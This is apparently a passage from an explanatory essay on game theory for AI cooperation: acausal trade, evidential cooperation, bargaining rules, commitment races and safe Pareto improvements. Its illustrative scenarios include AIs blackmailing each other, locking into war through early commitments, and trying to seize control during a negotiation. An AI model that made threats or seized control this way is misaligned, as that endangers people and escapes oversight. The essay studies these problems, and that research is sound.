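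If α is too low, they defect forever. Meulemans and colleagues argue for a high α because simpler hypotheses should get more weight, and a universe with two identical agents takes only about half as much information to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This is a good argument when the agents are actual copies, such as two instances of one AI model, but it gives much less reason to expect cooperation between AIs that different developers built separately.

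The agents also need beliefs that include the truth about universes containing agents like themselves. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles can provide such beliefs, and they construct an alternative, the *reflective universal inductor*, which can predict agents that use the same inductor. Both solve the problem of mutual prediction by giving the agents a common predictor.

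## Acausal trade between agents that never meet

In *acausal trade*, two agents that cannot affect or observe each other each do something the other wants, because each can reason about how the other decides. Unlike agents that share an oracle, they may have no predictor in common. They may also differ in design and goals, and neither can check that the other has done its part.

Acausal trade fits a world with a singleton well. An AI with no serious rival on Earth has little reason to bargain there, but its advantage extends only as far as its influence. Light from some parts of the universe will never reach Earth. If the universe is large enough, other civilizations have probably built AIs in those parts, and some of those AIs may be singletons too. A singleton would make a good trading partner because it controls its whole region and can deliver what it offers.

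### From Drescher's book to the LessWrong wiki

Philosophers had the central idea before anyone applied it to AI. Leslie (1991) imagined a universe in two halves, with himself in one and his exact double in the other. If he throws a stone at a bird, his double throws one too. He called this "quasi-causing" the second throw, and thought it was as good as true causation for making sure things get done.

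In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher based a theory of ethics on what he called "subjunctive reciprocity". Like Hofstadter, he argued that players in the same position have the same right choice, so each can cooperate as a means to the other's cooperation without causing it. Drescher thought this justified some behavior that looks purely altruistic. He also discussed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the universe constantly branches, but he did not suggest cooperating with agents in other branches.

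LessWrong users often recommended the book, and one of them transcribed Drescher's 2009 talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. In the talk, Drescher argues that machines can make real choices even in a deterministic universe. Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory the same year. An agent that follows this theory also considers the consequences of its choice in places it can never reach.

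The LessWrong wiki had an article on acausal trade by March 2012, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Acausal trade*. The LessWrong team noted in *Gems from the Wiki* that Joshua Fox did most of the work on it. The article went further than Drescher, whose argument relied on the agents being alike. According to the article, the two agents need not be similar, and neither needs to know that the other exists, as long as each considers the other's existence likely enough.

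### A worked example

Suppose AI A and AI B are in regions that can never affect each other. Each can give up 2 units of its own value to create 5 units for the other. This could happen if A's goals need a lot of time and B's need a lot of space, and each has plenty of what the other needs. The table lists A's gain or loss first.

| | B gives | B does not give |
|---|---|---|
| A gives | 3, 3 | −2, 5 |
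| A does not give | 5, −2 | 0, 0 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each AI does better by 2 units if it keeps its resources, whatever the other does. But suppose A's giving is evidence that B gives too, and raises the probability of this by p. A then loses 2 units by giving but gains 5p on average, so it does better by giving when p is above 0.4. If A thinks B will give with probability 0.8 if A gives and 0.2 if it doesn't, p is 0.6 and A gains 1 unit on average by giving. If B will give with probability 0.9 in either case, p is 0 and A should keep its resources, even though B is very likely to give.

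Three things must hold for the trade to work:

- Each AI must be able to infer that the other probably exists. If A gives B only a 50% chance of existing, giving pays only if p, assuming B exists, is above 0.8. Below a 40% chance, no value of p is high enough.
- Each must know roughly what the other wants and be able to provide it. The other must also care about what happens in a region it will never see, as an AI that wants paperclips everywhere does and one that wants them only nearby does not.
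- Each AI's choice must depend on this reasoning about the other, so that p is high enough.

The last condition also addresses the worry that A might plan to give and then change its mind, since B will never find out. If B predicts A well, it predicts the change of mind too. A can cheat safely only if B predicts it badly, and in that case B has no reason to give.

### Simulating the partner or proving things about it

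The most direct way for A's choice to depend on B's is for A to simulate B and give only if the simulated B gives. If B does the same, they run into the endless regress that Howard noticed in programs that run each other. With simulation, though, even a causal decision theorist can have a reason to give. If B runs a detailed simulation of A, A may be the simulated version, whose choice causes B's. That matters to A if it cares about the world outside the simulation.

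Agents can avoid the regress of simulating each other by using proofs instead, as two FairBots do. In 2023 Critch argued that distant civilizations would therefore rely more on arguments about each other than on simulations. The argument from Payor's lemma, for example, takes only a few lines.

However, a FairBot reads its opponent's code, and an AI can't read the code of a distant AI it never meets. It can prove at most a conditional statement, such as that any AI following a certain rule would give to any other that follows it. It must then estimate how many AIs follow that rule, and its potential partners must make the same estimate about AIs like it. The theorems about modal agents don't cover these estimates. The problem is easier if one agent can observe the other, perhaps because it lives later, since then only the observed agent has to predict what the other will do.

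### Relying on similar reasoning

Instead of modeling others, an agent could also rely on the fact that they reason as it does. Hofstadter called this idea superrationality, and *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applied it to the whole universe. Researchers now call the proposal *evidential cooperation in large worlds* (ECL). Unlike trade between agents that simulate each other, ECL might be possible for people.

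Oesterheld imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 unit to her, or help to build a happy society with interesting art and science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with other values. Somewhere else, an art lover lives in a world that is full of fascinating things but also contains much suffering, which she could easily relieve. If the two think alike, each one's decision to help the other is evidence that the other helps too, and both gain.

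An agent doesn't have to find a partner who can return the favor. Suppose all the agents make the same decision, and each can create either b units for its own values or c units for each of k others chosen at random. If they all help others, each agent is helped k times on average and receives an average of kc units. Helping is better when kc is greater than b, so an agent's own values get no priority over anyone else's.

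People's decisions are far less closely linked than this. When Hofstadter put a similar game to 20 friends and colleagues in 1983, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. One of the cooperators had tossed a coin, and another did not want a journal to record him as a defector. Oesterheld accepted that most links between agents would be weak, but argued that their number would make up for this. If an agent's cooperation raises the chance that each of a billion others cooperates by one percentage point, it can expect 10 million more cooperators. With so many largely independent decisions, the number of extra cooperators would almost certainly be large, so the agent is not betting on a tiny chance of a huge reward.

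The universe has to contain enough agents, and Oesterheld pointed out that several mainstream theories imply that it does. The simplest is that space is infinite, which the physicist Max Tegmark described in 2003 as the most popular cosmological model.

Learning more about the other agents can weaken this kind of cooperation. In one of Oesterheld's stories, a postal worker who can predict people's answers almost perfectly tells each player in such a game that nearly all the others will defect. A player's own choice is then no longer useful evidence about the others' choices, so each player defects and the prediction comes true. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a 2024 list of objections and replies, notes that this is odd because learning a lot about one's partner helps in ordinary acausal trade, and suggests that the two cases may involve different kinds of knowledge. In the worked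 example, learning how B decides can raise p, but p falls to zero once B's actual decision is known.

### Treutlein's model

*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) models these ideas with game theory. One example shows where the gains come from. Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, in separate universes. Alice's utility is the total they both spend on her goals. Bob's goals have diminishing returns, so spending x units on them in one universe gives him √(2x) units of utility.

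- If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10, or about 3.2.
- If Alice spends 1 unit on Bob's goals and Bob spends 2 on hers, Alice gets 9 + 2 = 11 and Bob gets √2 + √6, or about 3.9.

Both gain because the first unit spent on Bob's goals in Alice's universe does much more for him than the last units he spends in his own.

The model then includes many agents who are unsure of each other's values. In a large world, an agent's own region is a negligible part of what it cares about, so its own sacrifice hardly matters. The significant loss comes from the other agents with its values making the same sacrifice. Suppose every agent can give up 2 units to create 5 for another value system, all of them decide alike, and a fraction q of them have the other values. If they all give, an agent's values gain 5q units per agent and lose 2(1 − q), so giving is worthwhile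 if q is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

Agents may disagree about q. Someone who takes their own values as evidence that such values are common will think the other side's values are rare, and the other side may think the same about theirs. Suppose two value systems both have square-root returns on resources, and each side gives the other's values the share of its resources that is best for both. The table shows how the gains shrink as each side thinks the other's values are rarer.

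| Each side's estimate of how common the other is | Share of resources given | Gain compared with no trade |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Stuart Armstrong had called this a "double decrease" because a rarer partner contributes less in total, so it is worth giving that partner less in return. With logarithmic returns, which diminish faster, the gains from trade fall more slowly.

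These calculations assume that the value created in different regions adds up. They therefore don't apply to an agent that cares about average happiness across the universe, or one that wants a theorem to be proved at least once somewhere.

Treutlein also needed an equilibrium in which cooperation is possible, and generalized one from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. In a *dependency equilibrium*, the players share a belief about how their actions are correlated, and each player's action is the best one given what it implies about the others' actions. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both can cooperate if each believes that, if they defected, the other probably would too. Treutlein proved that any outcome that is better than a Nash equilibrium for some players and worse for none is a dependency equilibrium. Like Tennenholtz's folk theorem for programs, this allows many outcomes. If the players'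 actions are independent, the only dependency equilibria are Nash equilibria.

The model therefore shows that cooperation is consistent, given suitable beliefs about how decisions are linked. Treutlein deliberately left open whether those beliefs are true. He also doubted that relying on similarity can be sharply distinguished from predicting a partner. To work out what a similar but not identical partner would do if the agent gave, the agent has to think through the partner's reasoning, which includes reasoning about the agent. This is again the problem of logical counterfactuals, but here nobody has seen the partner's code.

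### Bostrom's "Hail Mary"

The most unusual application is a fallback plan for AI safety. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, considered what to do if people have to build a superintelligent AI before they know how to give it good values. They could instead give it a goal that makes it follow the lead of other superintelligences that may exist elsewhere, and hope that some of those care about beings like humans. (A Hail Mary in American football is a long, desperate pass.)

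In the earliest version, the AI would copy whatever it thinks alien AIs build. This requires a definition of a good copy that counts a small human as more like a large human than a cylinder of the large human's size is. In another version, the AI would do what alien AIs would tell it to do if asked, so its programmers would have to define both "alien AI" and what such an AI "would" say.

Bostrom's new version uses acausal trade. The programmers make their AI want "cookies", Bostrom's name for objects that it cannot produce itself but that alien AIs can produce with very few resources, such as a particular one-megabyte file in each alien AI's territory. Alien AIs could make cookies in return for influence over what the local AI does on Earth. An alien AI that wanted to help humans could not do so directly, because it knows nothing about the individuals who live here, but it could use its influence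 to have the local AI help them.

Bostrom suggested multiplying the AI's main utility U₁ by (1 + γU₂), where U₂ is the fraction of alien AIs that make a cookie and γ sets how much the AI cares about this. If the attempt to load good values fails, the AI might want only to turn 10¹¹ galaxies into paperclips. With γ = 0.1, persuading 1% of alien AIs to make a cookie would multiply its utility by 1.001, so it would give up about 0.1% of its galaxies, or 10⁸. Bostrom's figure was 10⁹, which appears to leave out the factor of 0.1. He then assumed that the alien AIs capture 1% of this surplus, that 1% of them have human-friendly values, and that those values carry 1% of the weight in their decisions. This left 1,000 galaxies for humanity, or 100 with the correction. Either would be ample, but the three percentages are only illustrations.

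The cookie has to be something that a superintelligence could guess but a civilization like ours could not, because the AI should trade only with partners able to deliver. A superintelligence could make a septillion different files, so it doesn't need to guess the cookie exactly. Bostrom showed why the human genome would not work as a cookie for finding partners with human-like origins. No one else in a small universe has our DNA, while a very large universe has so many civilizations building such AIs that almost any genome is a cookie for one of them. An alien AI could then make a genome at random and still find a trading partner.

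Large numbers cause other problems too:

- If U₂ counts all superintelligences, an alien AI can gain influence by making copies of itself. Bostrom would count only those that arose independently.
- If very many alien AIs make cookies, each gets so little influence that the cost of the cookies uses up the gains. The AI could care only about the nearest ones.
- If many civilizations want the same kind of cookie, each can leave the others to pay for it. The AI could count only cookies made specifically to trade with it, which again means defining what would have happened otherwise.

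The proposal also requires alien AIs that engage in acausal trade. Bostrom thought that a good outcome might depend on such trade working out cooperatively even if nobody tried his plan.

### The objection from causal decision theory

As with copies, causal decision theorists ignore what A's choice merely reveals about B, so they leave p out of the calculation and keep the 2 units. Their position has substantial support. Oesterheld cites a survey in which about 30% of philosophers favored the causal answer to Newcomb's problem and 20% the other. Support for the causal answer was even higher among specialists in decision theory.

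A causal agent will commit to cooperating with its future copies, but not with distant AIs, whose minds do not descend from its own. If the many-worlds interpretation is right, however, an agent's future selves in different branches all descend from it, so a causal agent would have some reason to commit to cooperation between branches.

Another reply, which Treutlein mentions, is that even a small credence in evidential decision theory may be enough, because much more is at stake if it is right. But the same reasoning would favor any theory under which the stakes were large enough. Experiments can't settle the matter either, because, as Yudkowsky pointed out, the theories differ on what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, which nobody observes.

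### Do agents think alike only if they want alike?

A more serious problem for someone who accepts evidential reasoning is *which* agents' decisions are linked to their own. DiGiovanni's *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with others who share their values than with those who don't. In the extreme case, exact copies make perfectly linked decisions, but they have nothing to trade if they want the same things.

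In the same 2-for-5 trade, suppose two value systems are equally common, and an agent's decision to give raises the proportion of givers by s among those who share its values and by d among the rest. The agent's values gain 5 units from each additional giver among the rest and lose 2 from each additional giver who shares them. Giving is worthwhile only if 5d exceeds 2s, so d must be more than 0.4 times s. If s is 10 percentage points, a d of 5 points is enough but a d of 3 is not. Having billions of weakly linked agents, as Oesterheld does, doesn't change this threshold, because a larger population multiplies the gains and losses equally.

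Oesterheld had anticipated part of this objection. He argued that how an agent makes decisions is largely separate from what it values, so agents with all kinds of goals could use a theory such as evidential decision theory. That is plausible for two AIs that both work out the theory from first principles, but less so for people, whose interest in the idea may come from the same temperament and culture as their values. DiGiovanni's doubts are mainly about humans and early AIs, though he thinks they probably extend to advanced superintelligences.

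Practical advice based on ECL has been modest. Oesterheld recommended promoting cooperation and moral reflection, and above all making sure that future AIs reason well about decision theory. An AI that found the trade by itself could also stop if it discovered nobody to trade with, whereas an AI built to serve alien values would carry on. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group where some of this work took place, lists studies up to 2025, but its *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds (ECL)* states that the topic is not currently a priority.

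### Too many partners, and threats

Critics also compare acausal trade to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Pascal's argument leaves out the other possible gods who might punish that belief. Likewise, for every possible AI that would reward an action, another might reward the opposite, and no reasoner could consider them all.

In a 2023 essay, Critch argued that a civilization should consider what the whole population of such reasoners would broadly support and act on that, rather than look for individual partners. He expected this to yield norms more than trades, most likely norms about respecting boundaries, such as getting other civilizations' consent before entering their region. The advantage is that anyone can arrive at such a norm by reflection, without guessing what a particular alien wants.

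Some readers were not convinced, and one asked why civilizations would settle on norms when they could combine all their goals into a single utility function. Critch replied that they would first need rules for combining them, such as rules for dealing with anyone who had exaggerated their preferences to get a larger share. The reader also suggested that most of the population might be AIs that other civilizations had built by accident, with goals that are hard to guess. Critch offered no mathematical model of which norms would emerge, so his answer reduces the number of things to guess but does not show that people can guess them correctly.

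An agent that can offer benefits to a distant partner can also threaten to create things the partner hates. Soares and Fallenstein's remedy for blackmail, a policy of refusing, applies here too, but it works less well against a threatener that predicts badly or has committed to carrying out its threats regardless. Treutlein thought coercion should not matter in ECL, where nobody makes explicit threats, but conceded that it might enter through bargaining over how to compromise.

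Critch had heard that thinking about such threats had harmed some people's mental health, and he blamed dwelling on the worst possible trades. He added that civilizations can refuse whole categories of deals, much as countries impose embargoes. But he doubted that AI systems would automatically discover and obey such norms, so he did not think acausal reasoning would make AI safe.

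## Dividing the gains without communication

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation is the obvious outcome for two FairBots to agree on. Many other games have several good outcomes, and each player prefers a different one. Barasz and colleagues listed this among their open problems in 2014, writing that programs modeled on FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game but give no insight into how to resolve it. The problem is harder for acausal traders because they can't exchange offers.

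### Two programs that want different splits

Suppose two programs can share $10 if they agree on a split, and get nothing otherwise. If each accepts an equal split whenever PA proves that the other accepts it, Löb's theorem applies as it does to two FairBots, and both accept. The same argument works for any other split that both programmers happened to choose, such as 6–4 or 9–1. But if Row's program accepts only 6–4 and Column's accepts only 4–6 (with Row's share first), neither finds a proof, and both get nothing.

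Making the programs more flexible may not help. Suppose each agrees to its favorite split if PA proves that the other will agree to it, and otherwise settles for the other's favorite if PA proves that the other will agree to that. The numbered worlds used to calculate matches between modal agents give this result:

| World | Row's program agrees to | Column's program agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6–4 | 4–6 |
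| 1 | 4–6 | 6–4 |
| 2 and above | Nothing | Nothing |

In world 0 every claim of provability is true, so each program picks its favorite split. In world 1 each responds only to the other's choice in world 0, so each accepts the other's favorite. By world 2 neither program has chosen the same split in both earlier worlds, so there is no proof that it agrees to either, and both get nothing.

### Yudkowsky's fairness rule

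Yudkowsky proposed a way to deal with such disagreements in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), a post that came out of a MIRI workshop. His example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma between agents that know each other's source code. Each agent gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. One agent finds that its opponent will cooperate in only three rounds, which would give the agent 9 and the opponent 14. Accepting is better than getting 8, but if others can predict that an agent accepts such bargains, they will never offer it anything better.

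If the agent insists on 12 each and otherwise defects, it may face an opponent that honestly believes 11 for the agent and 13 for itself is fair. If both insist, both get 8. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. The agent can therefore accept 10 for itself and 11 for the opponent, which is better than 8 for both. The opponent gets less than the 12 it could have had, so it gains nothing from its different idea of fairness.

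The rule is easiest to calculate in the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The online explainer *ultimatum game* gives Yudkowsky's informal solution. Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer gets $6p on average. This is less than $5 when p is below 5/6, or about 83.3%. At exactly 83%:

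- The proposer expects 0.83 × $6 = $4.98, which is 2 cents less than a fair split would have brought.
- The responder expects 0.83 × $4 = $3.32, which is $1.68 less than a fair split and 68 cents less than it would get by always accepting.

The responder bears nearly the whole cost of the disagreement. Bearing it is worthwhile only if proposers can predict the responder's policy and adjust their demands. If a proposer would demand $6 regardless, the responder earns more by always accepting.

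The table extends the calculation to larger demands and compares it with acceptance rates from an experiment with people.

| Proposer demands | Rule accepts just under | Responder then expects about | People accepted | Proposer's average against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $3.33 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | $2.14 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 63% | $1.25 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | 56% | $0.56 | 20% | $1.80 |

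People punished large demands much more harshly than the rule calls for, which may be sensible if some responders are lenient. Suppose most responders accept a demand for $7 with probability 70%, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average, but a few accept with probability 90%, which earns $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is lenient, demanding $7 earns more on average than asking for $5, and the other responders would have to refuse more often to deter the larger demand.

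Stuart Armstrong suggested a more generous rule in the comments on Yudkowsky's post, under which each player gets what the other thinks is that player's fair share. In the four-round example, this gives the agent 11 and the opponent 12, which is better for both than 10 and 11. But each player's payoff then depends only on the other's idea of fairness, so players lose nothing by becoming stingier towards each other. One commenter pointed out that even a slight preference for harming others would make them do so. Yudkowsky's rule gives up a little value so that players lose by being stingy.

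Neither rule determines what is fair. Yudkowsky's post assumes that some "magical" definition of a fair outcome is available, partly because there is no standard unit in which to compare two agents' utilities. The 2017 post *Cooperative Oracles* formalizes the rule by giving each player a set of outcomes that it regards as fair, but the players still need some way to arrive at those sets. Agents that never meet would also have to guess what distant agents consider fair.

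### What a threat is worth

Economists have precise definitions of a reasonable bargain. The best known is the *Nash bargaining solution*. To find it, one subtracts from each player's payoff what that player would get if they failed to agree, then multiplies the results (Ray and Vohra 2024). The solution is the outcome with the largest product. If two players can share $10 and would otherwise get nothing, the product is x(10 − x), where x is one player's share in dollars, and it is largest when each gets $5.

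The result depends on what happens if the players disagree, which gives them a reason to make threats. Suppose the first player can make disagreement cost the second $4, at no cost to itself. The product becomes x(14 − x), which is largest at x = 7, so the first player gets $7 without having to carry out the threat.

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, a LessWrong user called Diffractor described how bargaining can reward threats. If one player can take an action they don't care about, but that the other would pay $1,000 to prevent, the ability to take it is worth $500 in such a bargain. This gives everyone an incentive to invent nastier ways to hurt others. Diffractor's first remedy was to count only fallbacks that each player would want to carry out if the talks failed. A commenter objected that an agent choosing a whole policy may do best by committing to a harsh fallback,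 in which case it would carry out the threat.

In 2022 Diffractor proposed the *ROSE value*, short for "random-order surplus extraction". With two players, one is picked at random to move first and claims everything it could gain by compensating the other just enough to agree. The other player claims any further gains that are available. The ROSE value is the average of the results over both orders.

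In a simple case, Alice can only make payments, while Bob has three possible actions:

| Bob's action | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Please himself | 0 | 4 |
| Help Alice | 8 | 2 |
| Harm Alice | −10 | 3 |

Helping Alice produces the highest total, 10, which they can divide by having Alice pay Bob. If Bob can't harm Alice, his fallback is to please himself. Helping her instead adds 6 to the total, and the Nash solution splits this gain equally, so Alice gets 3 and Bob gets 7.

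If Bob can harm Alice, threatening to do so improves his bargaining position, even though he would rather benefit himself than carry out the threat. With the threat in place, their combined payoff without an agreement is −7, and agreeing raises it by 17. Splitting that gain equally leaves Bob with 11.5 and Alice with −1.5, which is worse for her than if Bob had ignored her.

The ROSE value gives Bob 4, which is the most he could get without Alice's help, and gives Alice the remaining 6. The harmful action makes no difference because Bob would never choose it for its own sake.

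The ROSE value can give Bob very little. One reader imagined a baker who has already baked some bread and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away. Alice would pay him about a cent. The reader suggested that they should bargain before he buys the ingredients.

The ROSE value is also not immune to every threat. A player can still gain from an action that worsens all of the other player's responses except giving in. Diffractor argued that such a threat is rewarded only in proportion to what the threatener gets out of it, not the harm it would do. If the players cannot pay each other, a game may have several ROSE solutions, so they have to bargain over which one to use.

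### Commitment races

Players who cannot agree on what is fair may each try to commit first. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other then has to swerve. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *The Commitment Races problem* that advanced AIs could face strong pressure to do the same. His argument is about "consequentialists", meaning agents that consider only the expected consequences of their actions and not how the situation came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and readily make them, so whichever commits first can largely control the other.

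An agent that works out what another has committed to before deciding what to do has in effect moved second, regardless of which acted earlier in time. This can happen even if the two agents live in different eras or never meet. Each therefore has a reason to commit before thinking much about the other, although more thought would lead to better commitments.

The worst outcome is that both sides make commitments before either learns of the other's. Kokotajlo imagined two AIs that decide early on to punish bullies severely. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

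These definitions can easily conflict. Suppose two AIs can share $10, but the second has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each two thirds of its maximum, so the first gets $6.67 and the second $3.33. If the first AI follows Kalai–Smorodinsky and the second follows Nash, they demand a total of $11.67, and each regards the other as a bully.

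As a precaution, an AI could include an escape clause in its commitment, demanding 60% of the gains unless it finds that the other AI has made an incompatible commitment. But the Center on Long-Term Risk notes that an AI might leave the clause out, for fear that others would see it and make high demands to trigger it.

People rarely get into such disasters, but Kokotajlo thought AIs might be more prone to them because an AI could make a lasting commitment just by changing its code. He was not certain that the problem was big, but he thought "solving bargaining" might matter even more than giving AI good values.

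### Do updateless agents avoid the race?

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what the other side had done, so it seems safe from anyone who tries to commit first. Yudkowsky took roughly this view in reply to Kokotajlo. He thought that commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when an opponent appears committed. A responder who follows Yudkowsky's fairness rule accepts a demand for $6 slightly less than 5/6 of the time, no matter when the proposer committed to it, so the proposer gains nothing by committing earlier.

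The same reasoning works against a machine built to reject anything less than $9. If a proposer offers it $9 no more than 55% of the time, the machine gets at most $4.95 on average, so nobody has a reason to build one.

This is a good answer to an opponent who is looking for an advantage and can predict the agent's policy, but it is less convincing as a general solution.

Being updateless doesn't determine which policy an agent should follow. An updateless responder facing a causal proposer can demand $9 and get it, because the proposer foresees that it will refuse anything less. But two updateless agents cannot both get $9. In Chicken, each might regard the other's refusal to swerve as a threat to ignore, in which case they would crash. According to *ultimatum game*, nobody has derived a formal solution for this case from first principles. Yudkowsky said he was describing properties a solution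 should have and did not know how to derive one.

Another difficulty, as Kokotajlo pointed out, is that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once. An agent with limited time must decide how long to think before becoming updateless. It may commit to a foolish policy if it stops early, but if it keeps thinking, it may learn about other agents' commitments and lose bargaining power. Agents in a commitment race therefore have a reason to stop thinking before the others do.

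Finally, a stubborn opponent may have a good reason to be stubborn. It may have committed to demanding 60% because it correctly expected most others to give in. When it meets an agent that refuses, it carries out its threat and both lose, even though the refusing agent has not rewarded the threat.

Yudkowsky's rule limits the damage from small disagreements about fairness. A proposer who thinks $6 is fair fails to make a deal with the responder only 17% of the time. But a 17% chance of failure is high if failure means war rather than the loss of $10.

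Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, doubted that a good solution exists even in principle, and said he had made little progress on the problem since 2009. Kokotajlo was more hopeful. He expected rational AIs would probably do better than people, partly because they could put off thinking about their rivals until they had found a good way to bargain. He still considered the risk high enough to make it one of his priorities. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025; ASI is artificial superintelligence) now opens by admitting a potentially fatal flaw in its argument, but maintains that its proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two demands from escalating into disaster.

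### Safe Pareto improvements

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer took a different approach in 2022. They left open who should get what, and looked for ways to make disagreement less harmful. In their model, people or AIs called *principals* send delegates to play a game for them. As Levine explains, they asked whether the principals can change the delegates' available actions and incentives so that no principal does worse, without having to predict how the delegates will play. Such a change is a *safe Pareto improvement*. (A Pareto improvement makes someone better off and nobody worse off.)

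In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda of April 2026, A and B are negotiating over whose values a powerful new AI will have. A's program demands a 50% share, while B's demands 80% and sets off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each side then adds a clause to its program. The program still makes its original demand, but if the demands conflict and the other program also has the clause, both sides will try to seize control without using any doomsday device.

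The following table gives illustrative payoffs, with A's first. The device leaves both sides with 0, and a struggle without it is worth 20 to each side on average.

| Demands | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| A 50, B 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| A 20, B 80 | 20, 80 | 20, 80 |
| A 50, B 80 | 0, 0 | 20, 20 |

The clause changes nothing if the demands are compatible, and both sides gain if they conflict. The two sides don't have to agree on what is fair or know in advance which row they will end up in.

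The guarantee holds only if both sides make the same demands as they would have without the clause, but the clause gives them an incentive to demand more. Suppose B could safely get 50, or could demand 80 and have A give in with probability q. Without the clause, demanding 80 yields 80q on average, which is better than 50 if q is above 0.625. With the clause, B still gets 20 if A refuses, so demanding 80 yields 80q + 20(1 − q), which is better than 50 if q is above 0.5. If q is 0.55, B would therefore settle for 50 without the clause but demand 80 with it. Insurance has the same problem, since people who are covered may take more risks.

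A *surrogate goal* is another safe Pareto improvement. An AI's designers give it an extra goal that nobody else cares about, such as preventing a certain pattern from appearing on a screen. The AI gives in to threats against this goal as often as it would give in to equally credible threats against what it really values. A blackmailer then loses nothing by threatening to display the pattern instead, and can be given a slight incentive to do so. If the AI refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, no real harm follows.

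### When would each side agree?

Even if a change would benefit everyone who adopts it, each side may refuse to go first. It might fear that others will demand more once it has agreed to make conflict less harmful. The sides might also prefer different safe Pareto improvements, which would recreate the original bargaining problem.

In 2024 Anthony DiGiovanni, Jesse Clifton and Nicolas Macé gave conditions under which each agent in a program game would choose the same safe Pareto improvement. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, their version leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully given in to the others' demands. In the example above, A would get at least 20, which is what B's demand leaves for it, and B would get at least 50.

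The intuition resembles Yudkowsky's rule. If the fallback gives B no more than the 50 it would get by accepting A's demand, B gains nothing by holding out for 80, so A can offer the fallback without encouraging B to make aggressive demands.

The result depends on several assumptions that the Center on Long-Term Risk wants to relax or understand better:

- **Timing:** The agents commit independently of each other. Unpublished work suggests that the main argument may not need this, but the researchers still have to check it. An agent that commits first could influence what the others choose.
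- **Beliefs:** An agent must not expect those who reject the arrangement to bargain harder against those who accept it. If they would lose the fallback by doing so, this is reasonable. But they might set their demands according to crude information, such as whether an opponent uses safe Pareto improvements at all.
- **Verification:** Each agent must be able to check how the other's program would have responded to different commitments. Otherwise it cannot tell whether the other has raised its demands because of the fallback.

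One of the paper's algorithms also needs repair, because it offers the fallback unconditionally and so can be exploited. The researchers think a conditional offer would fix this but haven't confirmed it yet.

They are also unsure what it means for an agent not to raise its demands. Suppose an AI demands 60% whether or not its opponent accepts the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known beforehand that the opponent would refuse. Its demand does not depend on what the opponent does, yet the prospect of a less harmful conflict has still led it to demand more. Some researchers think an acceptable arrangement must prevent this too.

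Oesterheld has raised the more basic point that even if a safe Pareto improvement is better than the strategies the agents would otherwise have used, it may not be better than every other strategy they could choose. DiGiovanni and his colleagues tried to address this by finding an improvement that works for any initial set of programs.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that advanced AIs will probably use safe Pareto improvements without outside help. It mainly worries that people or early AIs will rule them out by accident. For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models recommend commitments that would rule out these improvements, and to develop ways for AI to help with the research.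 So far, its researchers have found that models mostly reason poorly about these concepts, even when given a lot of background material.

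## How the results entered cooperative AI

MIRI's theorems about programs don't depend on its premise of a single dominant AI, so researchers who expected many AIs could use them unchanged. The results reached these researchers partly through citations and partly through people who changed jobs, especially Andrew Critch.

### Critch's move to Berkeley

Critch was at MIRI in 2016 when he proved the bounded version of Löb's theorem. The title of that paper included the phrase "robust cooperation of bounded agents", which the 2019 journal version replaced with "a robust cooperation criterion for open-source game theory", wording more likely to interest economists. By then he had moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley.

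His research interests had broadened too. In 2020 he and David Krueger published *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, a long agenda that sorts problems by how many people or institutions give instructions and how many AI systems carry them out. Critch and Krueger thought companies would have commercial reasons to make one system serve one customer well, and they urged more work on cases where many people or institutions instruct many systems. In a blog post that November, Critch assessed how much different fields of AI research would help humanity survive.

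The 2022 paper on DUPOC and CUPOD, the bounded FairBot and its mirror image, brought these interests together. Critch and colleagues presented their theorems as applying to institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws much as a program reads source code. They credited MIRI research by LaVictoire and his coauthors with the idea that Löb's theorem should play a role in how agents reason about each other. They also argued that it was premature to study equilibria between the programs' designers, because a designer who can't foresee the outcome of a single match can hardly choose the best program.

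### What four founding texts cite

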